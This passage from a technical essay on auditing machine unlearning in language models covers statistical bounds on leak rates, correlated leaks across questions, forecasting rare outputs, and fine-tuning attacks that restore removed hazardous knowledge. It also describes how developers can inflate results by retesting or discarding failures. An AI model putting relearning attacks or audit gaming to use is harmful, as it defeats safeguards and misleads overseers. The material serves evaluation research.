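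An unlearned model is easier to test in one respect. Butler and Finelli show that testing time depends on how fast testers can supply inputs compared with how fast the system receives them in use. If both rates are ten inputs a second, demonstrating their reliability target takes over a million years. If the system receives one input a month and testers can still supply ten a second, it takes 16 days. A forgotten fact that few people ask about is closer to the second case, and a developer can sample answers from many copies of the model at once.

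Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, judged their basic message still valid after twenty years. Faster computers had made much longer tests possible, but with longer tests, doubts about the test equipment and about the "oracle" that decides whether an output is correct mattered more. In an unlearning audit, the scorer is the oracle, and even ten million answers scored as clean cannot rule out recovered knowledge that the scorer fails to detect.

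Littlewood and Strigini also objected when readers credited them with a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the claim, the confidence testers want and the system. Kaur's figure of 1.4 in 100,000 is not a fixed limit either.

### What to require after a failure and a repair

Littlewood and Wright studied what should happen when a test finds a failure. Their case was software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The operator offered to put the software through 5,000 simulated emergencies, or "demands", without a failure. A run of 4,603 failure-free demands would have been enough to show a failure probability below 0.1% with 99% confidence. A test that allows one failure needs 6,636 demands to support the same claim.

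A regulator will not license safety-critical software with a known fault, however, so engineers have to repair it after a failure. One proposal was to treat the repaired system as new and repeat the original test. This ignores the failure as well as the successful demands before it, so it is less cautious than it sounds. Littlewood and Wright point out that a system will pass if testers repeat the test often enough, even if nobody fixes anything.

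Their alternative counts every failure. Starting from a uniform prior, they calculate the total number of demands needed after each one, including those already made:

| Failures so far | Total demands for 99% probability that the failure rate is below 0.1% | Total demands for 99% probability of no failure in the next 46 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
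| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

If the goal is a failure rate below 0.1% and the software fails on demand 1,000, it must then complete 5,635 more demands without failing, which is harder than the original test. If it fails on demand 4,602, it needs only 2,033 more, which is easier. When the goal is instead a forecast for the next 46 demands, even that late failure leads to a longer test, of 4,627 further demands. Littlewood and Wright prefer the forecast partly for this reason, since a failure is evidence against the software whenever it occurs.

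Both columns assume that the repaired software fails as often as the old version did. This is pessimistic if the repair succeeds, but Littlewood and Wright concede that a bad repair could make the software worse by any amount. This is a serious concern for language models because another round of unlearning can change weights throughout the model. Srivastava treats every intervention as a new claim that needs its own evidence. An auditor should follow that rule by requiring each new version to pass at least a full-length test, regardless of how earlier versions performed.

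### Unlearning again until the model passes

Running a full-length test on every version is still not enough if the developer can keep trying. Suppose a developer tests an unlearned model until the first recovery, unlearns again, tests the new version, and repeats this until one version gives 299 clean attempts in a row. Suppose also that the extra unlearning suppresses only the leaks the tests found, and that every version has a true recovery rate of 1%.

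Each version has a 5% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of 14 versions passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. Most tests end early, so the developer needs only about 1,900 attempts on average to get a pass. The developer could then truthfully report that the released model had no recoveries in 299 attempts, and a reader who didn't know about the earlier versions would wrongly conclude that its rate was below 1%.

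The remedy is to divide the 5% risk of error among the versions. With 14 versions planned, each can have a risk of 5%/14, which raises the number of clean attempts required per version from 299 to 561. If the number of versions is unknown, version *j* can have a risk of 5%/[*j*(*j* + 1)], because these shares never add up to more than 5%. The first version then needs 368 clean attempts, the second 477 and the fourteenth 831. The total risk stays within 5% even if the results for different versions are related, but the attempts within each test must still be independent. Each version also needs new questions, since a developer who has seen the old ones may have trained the model on them.

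Leaving tests out of a report has the same effect as repeating them. A developer who tests 14 equally leaky models side by side and publishes only a clean result has the same 51% chance of getting one. Dropping individual attempts can be just as misleading. If an auditor makes 302 attempts, sees three recoveries and discards them as faulty runs, the remaining 299 appear to exclude a recovery rate of 1%. Including the three recoveries raises the upper bound to 2.5%.

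The developer should therefore publish not only a plan before the test but also a list of every version tested and every attempt made, so that readers can tell whether a passing result came on the first try or the fourteenth.

### Bounds that allow stopping at any time

An auditor can recalculate the zero-failure bound after every clean attempt, and stop when it is low enough, without weakening the guarantee. If the true rate is 1%, the bound can fall below it only if the first 299 attempts are all clean, and the chance of that is 5% however often the auditor checks.

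The guarantee weakens if the auditor keeps testing after a recovery and recalculates the bound each time. In the reactor example, a system that fails on exactly 0.1% of demands has a 1% chance of passing a test of 4,603 demands. If testers who see one failure extend the test to 6,636 demands, the system's total chance of passing rises to 1.6%. If they could keep extending the test in this way without limit, the system would eventually pass.

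Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, use a bound that stays valid whenever the tester decides to stop. The idea comes from gambling. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the recovery rate is below some value *u*. Each attempt multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ(*u* − *x*),

where *x* is 1 for a recovery and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bet. If the true rate is *u* or higher, the game is at best fair, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. So if the money does reach $20, the tester can stop at once and exclude *u* with 95% confidence.

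For *u* = 1%, a bet with λ = 1 reaches $20 after 302 clean attempts, but a single recovery loses 99% of the money. With λ = 0.5, reaching $20 takes 601 clean attempts, but a recovery loses only about half the money, which 137 more clean attempts would win back. The ordinary zero-failure test is the largest possible bet, λ = 1/(1 − *u*), which needs only 299 clean attempts but loses all the money on one recovery. Li and colleagues average over many bet sizes, so the tester does not have to choose one in advance.

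They apply the method to a somewhat different quantity, the probability that the next output contains a kind of failure testers have not yet seen. In simulations based on about 5,000 recorded sessions of AI coding agents, their bound held throughout the first 3,000 sessions in 97.3% of trials. Showing that the probability was below 10% took an average of 3,045 sessions, whereas 29 clean sessions would exclude a fixed rate of 10%. Early on, about 15% of sessions contained a new kind of failure, so the test had to continue until most kinds had appeared. An auditor of an unlearned model should count every recovery, not only new kinds, because a repeat of a known leak is still a recovery.

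The method does not make it safe to pool attempts from different versions of a model. Li and colleagues can use old results because their target can only fall as the list of known failures grows. They call the problem "hopeless" if the rate can change arbitrarily between attempts. Another round of unlearning might raise the recovery rate, so attempts that recovered nothing from an earlier version do not bound the new version's rate. The betting has to start again with each version, and the 5% risk must again cover all the versions together.

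### An auditor who runs *m* tests

Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, build the number of attempts into a model of regulation. A company unlearns personal data more or less thoroughly, and an auditor runs *m* independent tests for traces of the data. The auditor has zero tolerance, so one positive test is enough for a fine. The thoroughness of the unlearning is measured by ε, which limits how far the unlearned model can differ statistically from one retrained without the data. Complete deletion corresponds to ε = 0. The probability that the auditor detects a violation is

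1 − ξ^*m* × e^(−*m*ε),

where ξ is slightly below 1 and allows for false alarms.

With ξ = 1, this is the zero-failure calculation again, with e^(−ε) as the chance that a single test finds nothing. At ε = 0.1, one test finds nothing 90.5% of the time, and 30 tests give a 95% chance of detection. This is a best case, because Lin and colleagues assume that the auditor always has the most powerful test the theory allows. They use ξ = 0.99 in their simulations. At that value, a rule that allows no failed tests would wrongly flag a company that had deleted everything 26% of the time over 30 tests.

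Lin and colleagues model an auditor who pays for each test and a company whose model becomes less accurate when it unlearns thoroughly. They find that when fines are high and deletion requests are already common, the auditor does best to run fewer tests as requests increase. The company then unlearns less thoroughly, which makes violations easier to detect. They also find that the auditor always does better by announcing the number of tests in advance, although an auditor who cares enough about fine revenue will then run fewer tests and accept weaker unlearning.

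These results, like the sample sizes and pass rates given earlier, rely on a detection formula that assumes the tests are independent. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that tests on the same model may make correlated errors, which would make additional tests less useful. If all 30 tests always succeeded or failed together, they would detect a violation 9.5% of the time, the same as a single test.

Butler and Finelli warn of the same mistake in systems that run three separately written programs and take a majority vote. If each program fails once in 10,000 hours, independence implies that two will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. If two actually failed together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably still show no joint failures, and the engineers might conclude that the failures were independent. In an experiment they cite, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions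 of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicted. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so separately written programs tend to fail on the same ones. Questions about a forget set can differ in the same way, with many leaks on a few questions and none on the rest.

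## Many samples from the same questions

If some questions leak more readily than others, the 80,000 clean answers in the invented audit do not share one recovery rate. The auditor then has to specify which rate the audit bounds. The same data support three different 95% upper bounds, all on the chance that a sampled answer contains the forgotten knowledge:

| Rate that the auditor wants to bound | 95% upper bound | Clean trials behind it |
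|---|---|---|
| Average over these 400 questions | 0.0037% | 80,000 |
| Worst of these 400 questions | 1.49% | 200 |
| Average over the population from which the auditor drew the questions at random | 0.75% | 400 |

All three assume that repeated answers to one question are independent. This should hold when software draws each answer afresh. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) tested the assumption on 500 math problems, with a small Llama model giving 256 answers to each problem in each of five sessions. The model's success rate on a given problem varied between sessions hardly more than chance would produce, with a correlation of about 0.0007.

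### The average over the questions asked

Call the questions' recovery rates *p*₁ to *p*₄₀₀ and their average *p̄*. The chance that all 80,000 answers are clean is

[(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*₄₀₀)]^200.

The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means says that the product of 400 non-negative numbers is never larger than their average raised to the power 400. The numbers in the brackets have an average of 1 − *p̄*, so the chance of a clean audit is at most

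(1 − *p̄*)^80,000.

This is the chance of a clean audit if every question leaked at the average rate, and unequal rates can only lower it. For example, with two questions and one answer each, rates of 10% and 10% give an 81% chance of no leak, while rates of 0% and 20% give 80%. If *p̄* were above 0.0037%, the chance of a clean audit would be below 5%, so the bound holds however the leaks are spread over the questions.

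*Confidence intervals for average success probabilities* (Mattner and Tasto, 2014) uses the same inequality and also covers audits that find some recoveries. At 95% confidence, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit remains valid for an average of unequal rates unless all attempts but one succeed, so an auditor can still use it if a few answers leak. The one-sided lower limit can be slightly too high after exactly one success, which several earlier papers had overlooked.

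The average weights each question by its number of answers, so it can hide a question that leaks far more than the rest. If one question leaks in 1.4% of its answers and the other 399 never leak, the average is only 0.0035%. But someone who asks the leaky question 100 times has a 76% chance of getting the unlearned fact at least once.

### The worst question

Suppose the worst of the 400 questions leaks in more than 1.49% of its answers. The chance that all 200 answers to that question are clean is then less than 5%. A clean audit also requires clean answers to the other questions, which can only lower the chance. After a clean audit, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that none of the 400 questions leaks at a rate above 1.49%.

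The auditor does not need to divide the 5% risk among the 400 questions, as they would among successive versions of a model, because they claim that every question is below 1.49% only if every question comes out clean. They would make this claim falsely only if the worst question was at or above 1.49% and still came out clean, and the chance of that is below 5% whether the audit has 4 questions or 4,000. Dividing the risk, known as the Bonferroni correction, would raise the bound for each question from 1.49% to 4.4%.

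The auditor needs to apply a correction if they pick out the clean questions after seeing the results. If every question leaked in 1.5% of its answers, about 19 of the 400 would still come out clean, and an auditor who reported a bound of 1.49% for those 19 would be wrong about all of them. But the highest of the 400 individual bounds is a valid bound on the worst question's leak rate, because it is at least as high as that question's own bound. If one question had leaked once and the rest had stayed clean, the auditor could report a bound of 2.35% for the worst question.

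Scholten and colleagues compute a separate bound for each question, which suits a claim about one question chosen in advance. Each bound has 99% confidence, so across their 55 Harry Potter questions the chance that at least one bound is too low could be as high as 42%.

Sampling more answers per question does lower the bound on the worst rate. With 1,000 clean answers to each question, it would be 0.30%.

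### The population behind the questions

A forget set usually allows many more questions than an auditor can ask. If the auditor drew the 400 questions at random from a larger population, the audit also bounds that population's average recovery rate, *μ*.

A question with rate θ gives 200 clean answers with probability (1 − θ)^200. This is at most 1 − θ, the probability that the first answer is clean. Averaging this bound over the population shows that a randomly drawn question passes with probability at most 1 − *μ*, so 400 independently drawn questions all pass with probability at most (1 − *μ*)^400. If *μ* were above 0.75%, the probability that all 400 pass would be less than 5%.

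The proof uses only one answer to each question. In the worst case, 0.75% of the questions leak every time and the rest never do, so the first answer shows which type a question is and the other 199 add nothing. More answers to the same 400 questions therefore cannot push the bound below 0.75% without a further assumption. With one clean answer to each of 80,000 randomly drawn questions, the bound would be 0.0037%.

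Real questions can come close to this worst case. Under greedy decoding, each question either always leaks or never does, and a very low top-p has nearly the same effect.

The extra answers do help with a different claim, about how many questions leak noticeably. After one clean answer to each of 400 questions, as many as 7.5% of the population's questions could still leak a tenth of the time. After 200 clean answers to each, that share is at most 0.75%, because a question with a 10% leak rate would almost certainly have revealed itself. In general, the share of questions that leak at a rate of *t* or more is at most

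0.75% / [1 − (1 − *t*)^200].

This gives 0.79% for questions that leak in at least 1.49% of their answers, and 4.1% for those that leak in at least 0.1%. If the auditor also had good reason to believe that no question leaks in more than 10% of its answers, the bound on the population average would fall to 0.075%.

The population bound holds only if the questions were drawn at random. If the auditor wrote or selected them by hand, only the bounds for those 400 questions apply. If the 400 questions are the whole sampling frame, no questions are left unasked, so the bound of 0.0037% covers the frame's average. This would be true of TOFU's questions about its 20 forgotten authors, if the auditor makes no claim about other wordings.

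### Assuming a correlation

The bounds on the two averages, 0.0037% and 0.75%, differ by a factor of 200. An auditor can get a figure in between by assuming how alike the answers to one question are. The usual measure is the intra-cluster correlation,

ρ = Var(θ) / [*μ*(1 − *μ*)],

where Var(θ) is the variance of the recovery rate across questions. When leaks are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that a second answer to a question leaks, given that the first one did. It is 0 if all questions have the same rate and 1 if each question either always leaks or never does.

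Survey statisticians have long faced this problem, because members of one household tend to give similar answers. They divide the sample size by the "design effect", 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of answers per household or, here, per question. With *m* = 200 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 20.9, so 80,000 answers count as about 3,830 independent ones and the bound is 0.078%. One question never counts for more than 1/ρ independent answers, 10 in this case, however many answers the auditor samples.

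*Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* proposed modifying the exact binomial interval for survey data. The US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) uses an interval of this kind with an effective sample size and describes it as generally conservative.

An alternative is the beta-binomial model, in which the questions' rates follow a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution. In that model ρ = 1/(*a* + *b* + 1), so ρ = 0.1 means *a* + *b* = 9. The chance that a random question gives 200 clean answers is

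B(*a*, *b* + 200) / B(*a*, *b*),

where B is the beta function. Setting the 400th power of this chance to 5% gives *a* = 0.00234. The average rate is then *a*/9, or 0.026%, a third of the figure from the design effect.

| Assumed ρ | Bound from the design effect | Bound from the beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0037% | 0.0037% |
| 0.1 | 0.078% | 0.026% |
| 0.3 | 0.23% | 0.068% |
| 0.5 | 0.38% | 0.13% |
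| 1 | 0.75% | 0.75% |

The methods disagree because the design effect describes the variance of the number of leaks, while a zero-recovery bound depends on the chance of seeing none. Bay and Yearick note that their formula is exact for the precision of an average success rate, but that the chance of at least one success depends on the whole distribution of rates.

In the beta-binomial example, a question that leaks at all in 200 answers leaks about seven times on average, though some leak far more often. An audit is clean only if it has no such clusters of leaks, whatever their size, so the 80,000 answers are equivalent to about 80,000/7, or 11,500, independent ones. Using the design effect would instead mean dividing by 21, because the variance depends more on the largest clusters.

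The lower figure relies on the shape of the Beta distribution, which includes many questions with very low rates. If every leaky question instead leaked in about a tenth of its answers, the correlation would still be 0.1, but each cluster would contain about 20 leaks and the bound would be 0.075%. This is about the worst pattern possible at that correlation, so the design effect's 0.078% is a safe figure if ρ is 0.1. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives a template that bases the bound on a statistical model of the dependence instead of the effective sample size. For a clean audit, following the template can lower the bound by a factor of three because of an assumption that can't be checked against the data.

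An auditor cannot estimate ρ from the data either. The standard estimator compares how much results vary between questions with how much they vary within them. When every answer is clean, both quantities are zero, so the estimate is 0/0. Bay and Yearick warn that the estimator also fails on benchmarks with many problems the model never solves, and advise replacing negative estimates with zero. An auditor should not set ρ to zero by default, since that gives the lowest possible bound.

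The auditor must therefore get ρ from another source. Bay and Yearick found values between 0.41 and 0.61 on two sets of math problems, using 10,000 answers per problem from two Llama 3 models. For such values, they recommend sampling about two answers per problem and using the remaining samples on more problems. Unlearned models also show strong correlations, although recalling forgotten facts is a different task from solving math problems.

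### How unequal the leak rates are

The leak@k measurements on TOFU directly test whether all questions leak at the same rate. If they did, and a single answer leaked with probability *L*, at least one of *k* answers would leak with probability 1 − (1 − *L*)^*k*. The table compares this prediction with what Reisizadeh and colleagues measured for LoUK, an existing unlearning method, and RULE, their own method.

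| Answers per question | LoUK, measured | LoUK, if rates were equal | RULE, measured | RULE, if rates were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 8 | 0.204 | 0.331 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| 32 | 0.372 | 0.800 | 0.019 | 0.032 |
| 128 | 0.602 | 0.998 | 0.041 | 0.120 |

If every question had the same leak rate, nearly all of them would have leaked within 128 answers from the LoUK model, but about 40% did not. For RULE, the measured figure of 0.041 is about a third of the equal-rate prediction. RULE's rate of 0.001 per answer is rounded, but even a true rate of 0.0005 would give 0.062 over 128 answers, well above 0.041.

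The first two points of such a curve are enough to calculate ρ. The chance that two answers to the same question both leak is twice the rate for one answer minus the rate at which at least one of two leaks. For LoUK, the rate for two answers is 0.081, so this chance is 0.017 and ρ is about 0.3. The same calculation gives about 0.4 for the original model and 0.5 for the retrained one, whose "leaks" are guesses. A value of 0.1 would be too optimistic for all three models. At ρ = 0.3, the design effect gives a bound of 0.23% for the invented audit.

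Ignoring the correlation makes a clean result look like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose an auditor picks 20 TOFU questions at random and samples 128 answers to each from the RULE model. If the auditor treated the 2,560 answers as independent, each with a 0.1% chance of leaking, they would expect a clean result only 8% of the time. The measured curve implies a 43% chance of a clean result, because most questions hardly ever leak. With all 400 questions, about 16 would leak at least once in 128 answers, so even this model would almost certainly fail the hypothetical audit.

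Unequal rates can also change which method looks best. On a single answer, LoUK leaks less than half as often as another method, BLUR-NPO (0.049 against 0.109), but over 128 answers LoUK leaks more often (0.602 against 0.552).

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how such curves arise. For a single question, the chance of having seen no success shrinks by a constant factor with every attempt. The average of this chance over many questions can fall much more slowly, because the easy questions succeed early and the hard ones remain. If enough questions have success rates close to zero, the average follows a power law, shrinking by the same factor each time the number of attempts doubles. They found this pattern for math problems and for jailbreaks of several commercial models. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every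 jailbreak prompt eventually worked on it, which left no group of very hard prompts to slow the fall.

Reisizadeh and colleagues fit a power law to their curves too, but it describes LoUK poorly. The fitted curve gives 0.52 at 128 answers, while the measured value is 0.602 and still rising quickly. An auditor who used the fit to forecast leakage over thousands of answers would probably underestimate it.

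The gap between greedy and sampled answers is even wider with larger samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 answers from each of five models to each of the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B's greedy answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of its 10,000 sampled answers was harmful for 74%. For Olmo 3 7B, the shares were 0.3% and 17.9%.

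Wording alone can greatly change the rate. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that sampling cannot measure a success rate well below one divided by the number of samples. They therefore fit a distribution of rates to all the questions, using the number of questions with no successes as one data point. That works when other questions have successes. After a clean audit, every question is in the group with no successes, and the data don't show how the rates are spread within that group.

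### What token probabilities add

Counting leaks discards the information in the model's probabilities. Someone with access to them can feed in a question followed by the forgotten answer, then multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens (words or parts of words). One pass through the model thus gives the chance of sampling exactly that answer, without drawing any samples.

Suppose a model gives the forgotten answer with a probability of one in a thousand for one question and one in a trillion for another. In 200 samples per question, the exact answer usually won't appear for either, although each sample is a billion times more likely to leak it for the first.

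In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such probabilities to forecast failures that have not yet happened. They call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behavior its "elicitation probability". They aim to predict the highest elicitation probability among many future queries from a much smaller test set drawn from the same distribution.

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), which spreads out the very small values. They then take the ten highest scores in the test set and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. The fit relies on a result from extreme value theory that the upper tails of many distributions take one of a few standard forms, and they assume the Gumbel form. Extending the line to a share of 1/*n* gives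 the forecast for the worst of *n* queries.

The logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the highest probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, the exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for 100,000.

For the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to obtain instructions for making it. Jones and colleagues used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. Their method, which fits only the highest scores, came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, and it underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores,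 had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time.

Another of their tests is closer to a clean audit, because they chose a threshold that no query in the test set had reached. They forecast what share of all queries would reach it, measuring each query by the probability of one revealing keyword given the words before it. The tail fit was off by a factor of six or seven on average, and the bell curve by a factor of at least 2,000. A zero-failure bound from the same data would only put the share below about 3/*m* for *m* test queries. The forecast is more specific, but it has no confidence level, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work.

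The probability of one fixed sentence also understates the recovery rate, because the model could reveal the same fact in other words. A low probability therefore proves little, although a high one proves that the knowledge can come out. To address this, Jones and colleagues estimated elicitation probabilities in a smaller experiment by sampling 100 to 500 answers per query and searching them for a keyword. The forecasts were still accurate, with an average error of about 0.17 orders of magnitude. But this method requires queries whose sampled answers include some successes. In the invented audit, every observed frequency is zero, so the auditor would have no scores to fit a line to and would have to use token probabilities instead.

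Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to count all wordings without sampling huge numbers of answers. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each answer by how much less likely the normal model is to give it. If half of the unsafe model's answers are harmful and the normal model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them, the estimated rate is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. The technique needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for the same accuracy. They could estimate rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 harmless answers from the normal model would only show that the rate is below 0.6%.

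An auditor of an unlearned model could try sampling answers from the original model, which still produces the forgotten facts. The estimate would be too low if the unlearned model tends to reveal those facts in wordings that the samples miss because the original rarely uses them. Comparing the two models also requires the probabilities that each assigns to the same answers, which an outside auditor who can only send prompts may not be able to get.

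## Fine-tuning runs as attempts

Auditors can usually do only a few fine-tuning runs, such as the 20 clean ones in the invented audit, so the upper bounds are high. A run also involves choices about data and training that a prompt does not.

### A relearning test, step by step

The auditor first chooses the training data. If the auditor fine-tunes on the forget set itself, a recovery is ambiguous, because the fine-tuning may have taught the facts again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this by splitting the unlearned facts into five parts, fine-tuning on four (628 facts) and testing on the fifth (157 facts). One of their datasets paired twentieth-century events with their years. Learning one event's year does not reveal another's, so whatever the model regained on the fifth part must still have been in its weights.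 For facts from the model's original training, the attack restored at least 88% of the earlier accuracy after every unlearning method that had left the model's other abilities largely intact.

Unlearning looked more robust when the model had learned the facts in later fine-tuning rather than in original training. Models learn TOFU's facts about fictitious authors through fine-tuning, so a failure to recover those facts by relearning may overstate how robust unlearning is for knowledge from original training.

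An attacker may also have only loosely related data. Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) test both situations on models that read images as well as text in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*. They fine-tune the models either on varying amounts of data like the forget set or on related data from elsewhere, with the original model supplying the training answers.

The auditor then sets the number of steps (updates to the weights), the learning rate (which controls the size of each update) and the seed (a number that determines the random choices in training). After fine-tuning, the auditor tests the model for the knowledge and compares its score with a threshold.

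Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, fine-tuned each of 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 50 documents from the WMDP forget set. They made five passes through the documents, a little over 60 steps, and then measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions about biology and hacking. The version unlearned with RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activity on hazardous topics, regained 0.27 in accuracy, and the version unlearned with a variant called Adaptive-RMU regained 0.30. On the biology questions, the RMU version rose from 0.329 to 0.694, compared with 0.698 for the original model.

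The choice of threshold matters here. If a recovery meant regaining at least 0.1 in accuracy, seven of the 11 runs would count as failures, and none of the seven would be evidence of good unlearning:

- Three versions had never lost the knowledge, so there was nothing to regain.
- Three had collapsed into near-random answers to all questions and regained at most 0.012.
- One, unlearned with a method called DPO, regained only 0.059 because it had lost so little. Its biology score returned exactly to the original 0.698.

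A better measure is the share of the lost accuracy that fine-tuning restores:

(score after fine-tuning − score before it) / (original score − score before it).

On the biology questions, this ratio is 99% for RMU and 100% for DPO. For a model that never forgot, the denominator is close to zero, so the auditor can see that the test does not apply. All five versions that had forgotten something but still worked returned to within about 0.02 of the original accuracy on both subjects.

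### What a few runs can exclude

If every run draws its random choices afresh, the runs on one model are independent, and the zero-failure formula gives these 95% bounds:

| Runs without a recovery | Upper bound on the recovery rate per run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single failed run excludes only recovery rates above 95%. A single success is more informative, because it proves that the attack can work. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, report such a success against their own unlearning method. They fine-tuned unlearned models for one pass over the forget set, using two model sizes, three TOFU forget sets and a single seed (42). The attack lowered a combined score for forgetting and general usefulness by 69% on average, compared with 61% for PDU, a competing method.

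Toufikuzzaman and colleagues ran this attack with one seed, although they use five for their main results. One seed was enough to reveal the weakness, but it would have been far too few to claim resistance if the score had held steady. The attack also trained on the facts it tested, so the 69% does not separate knowledge that survived unlearning from knowledge the models relearned.

After five failed runs, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that most runs of this kind fail. If at least half of all runs recovered the knowledge, the chance of five failures in a row would be at most 3.1%. This gives little assurance to a developer who releases the weights, since anyone can then start another run.

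### What varies from run to run

The seed usually determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of any added weights. The auditor can also draw a new random subset of the training data for each run. The unlearned model, fine-tuning method, learning rate and number of steps normally stay fixed, so repeating the run with different seeds bounds the recovery rate only at that setting.

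Some tests do not even vary the seed. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined RepNoise, a defense that pushes a model's internal activity on harmful questions toward random noise. The original test code presented the training data in a fixed order and used greedy decoding, so it contained no randomness. Twenty repetitions would have given the same result and counted as one attempt. Qi and colleagues kept the model, data, settings and code the same, but turned on random shuffling and ran the attack with five seeds. Changing the seed was enough to make the defense fail.

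Fine-tuning with new random seeds also defeated TAR, which unlearns knowledge about weapons and then trains the model to withstand simulated fine-tuning attacks. For both defenses, the results could change greatly with a different implementation of the training software, slightly different settings or a small change to the prompt template in the final test.

TAR's developers had claimed resistance after testing it against 28 attacks, most of them fine-tuning runs with different settings. A developer's list of settings is not a random sample, so these tests don't give an upper bound on the attack success rate. If 28 attacks drawn at random had all failed, the upper bound would be 10%.

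An auditor who wants to cover many settings can define a sampling frame, for example all learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.0001 on a logarithmic scale combined with several kinds of training data, and draw from it at random. Settings then play the role that questions played in the sampling audit, and seeds play the role of repeated answers. There are several ways to divide 20 runs, and if none recovers the knowledge, the 95% bounds are:

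| Design | Worst of the settings tried | Average over the frame |
|---|---|---|
| 1 random setting, 20 seeds | 14% | 95% |
| 4 random settings, 5 seeds each | 45% | 53% |
| 20 random settings, 1 seed each | 95% | 14% |

The last design is usually the best because an attacker can choose the settings. But its 14% is an average over the frame, and an attacker who tunes the settings after each failure can do much better than one who picks them at random.

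All 20 runs also start from the same unlearned model, so they bound the recovery rate only for that model. The unlearning method might produce a model that is easier to attack next time. A claim about the method would require unlearning the original model 20 times, with new seeds, and attacking each result.

### Failure at 100 steps, certain recovery at 1,000

Suppose that fine-tuning always restores the knowledge, but takes between 300 and 600 steps depending on the seed. An auditor who does 20 runs and stops each at 100 steps will see 20 failures and report an upper bound of 14% on the recovery rate. That bound is correct for 100 steps, where the true rate is zero, but the rate at 1,000 steps is 100%. Even 10,000 failures at 100 steps, which would lower the bound to 0.03%, would not rule out that every run recovers the knowledge by 1,000 steps.

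A relearning bound should come with the number of fine-tuning steps, the learning rate and the amount of data, just as safe makers state the limits of their safes. Qi and colleagues give the example of the TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

Longer training weakens real defenses. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six defenses to four open models and fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs for three epochs, at each of three learning rates. Most of the defenses protect a model's refusals, and one adapts an unlearning method. All 72 runs made the model more harmful, by an average of 0.372 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. At the highest learning rate, the defended versions of Llama 3.1 8B scored within 0.013 of the undefended model after the same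 fine-tuning.

The study ran each combination of defense, model and learning rate only once, for 72 runs in total. Its most encouraging result is that the defense VAA kept harmfulness low on the model Zephyr throughout training, but this comes from only three runs. Even if those runs were random draws from a frame of learning rates, three failed attempts would exclude only recovery rates above 63%.

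Zloczower and colleagues recommend plotting success against the attacker's budget and confirming that doubling the budget does not help, a check that researchers already use for attacks on other machine-learning systems. They also quote the observation that few realistic attackers can run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

### Reporting the recovery curve

Reducing each run to a yes or no discards most of what the auditor measured. Suppose a model scored 70% on a multiple-choice test before unlearning and 25%, the level of chance, afterwards. A run counts as a recovery if it reaches 50%. If all 20 runs in one audit end at about 26%, and all 20 in another end at about 48% and are still rising, both auditors would report no recoveries and a bound of 14%. But a few more training steps would probably bring the runs in the second audit to the threshold.

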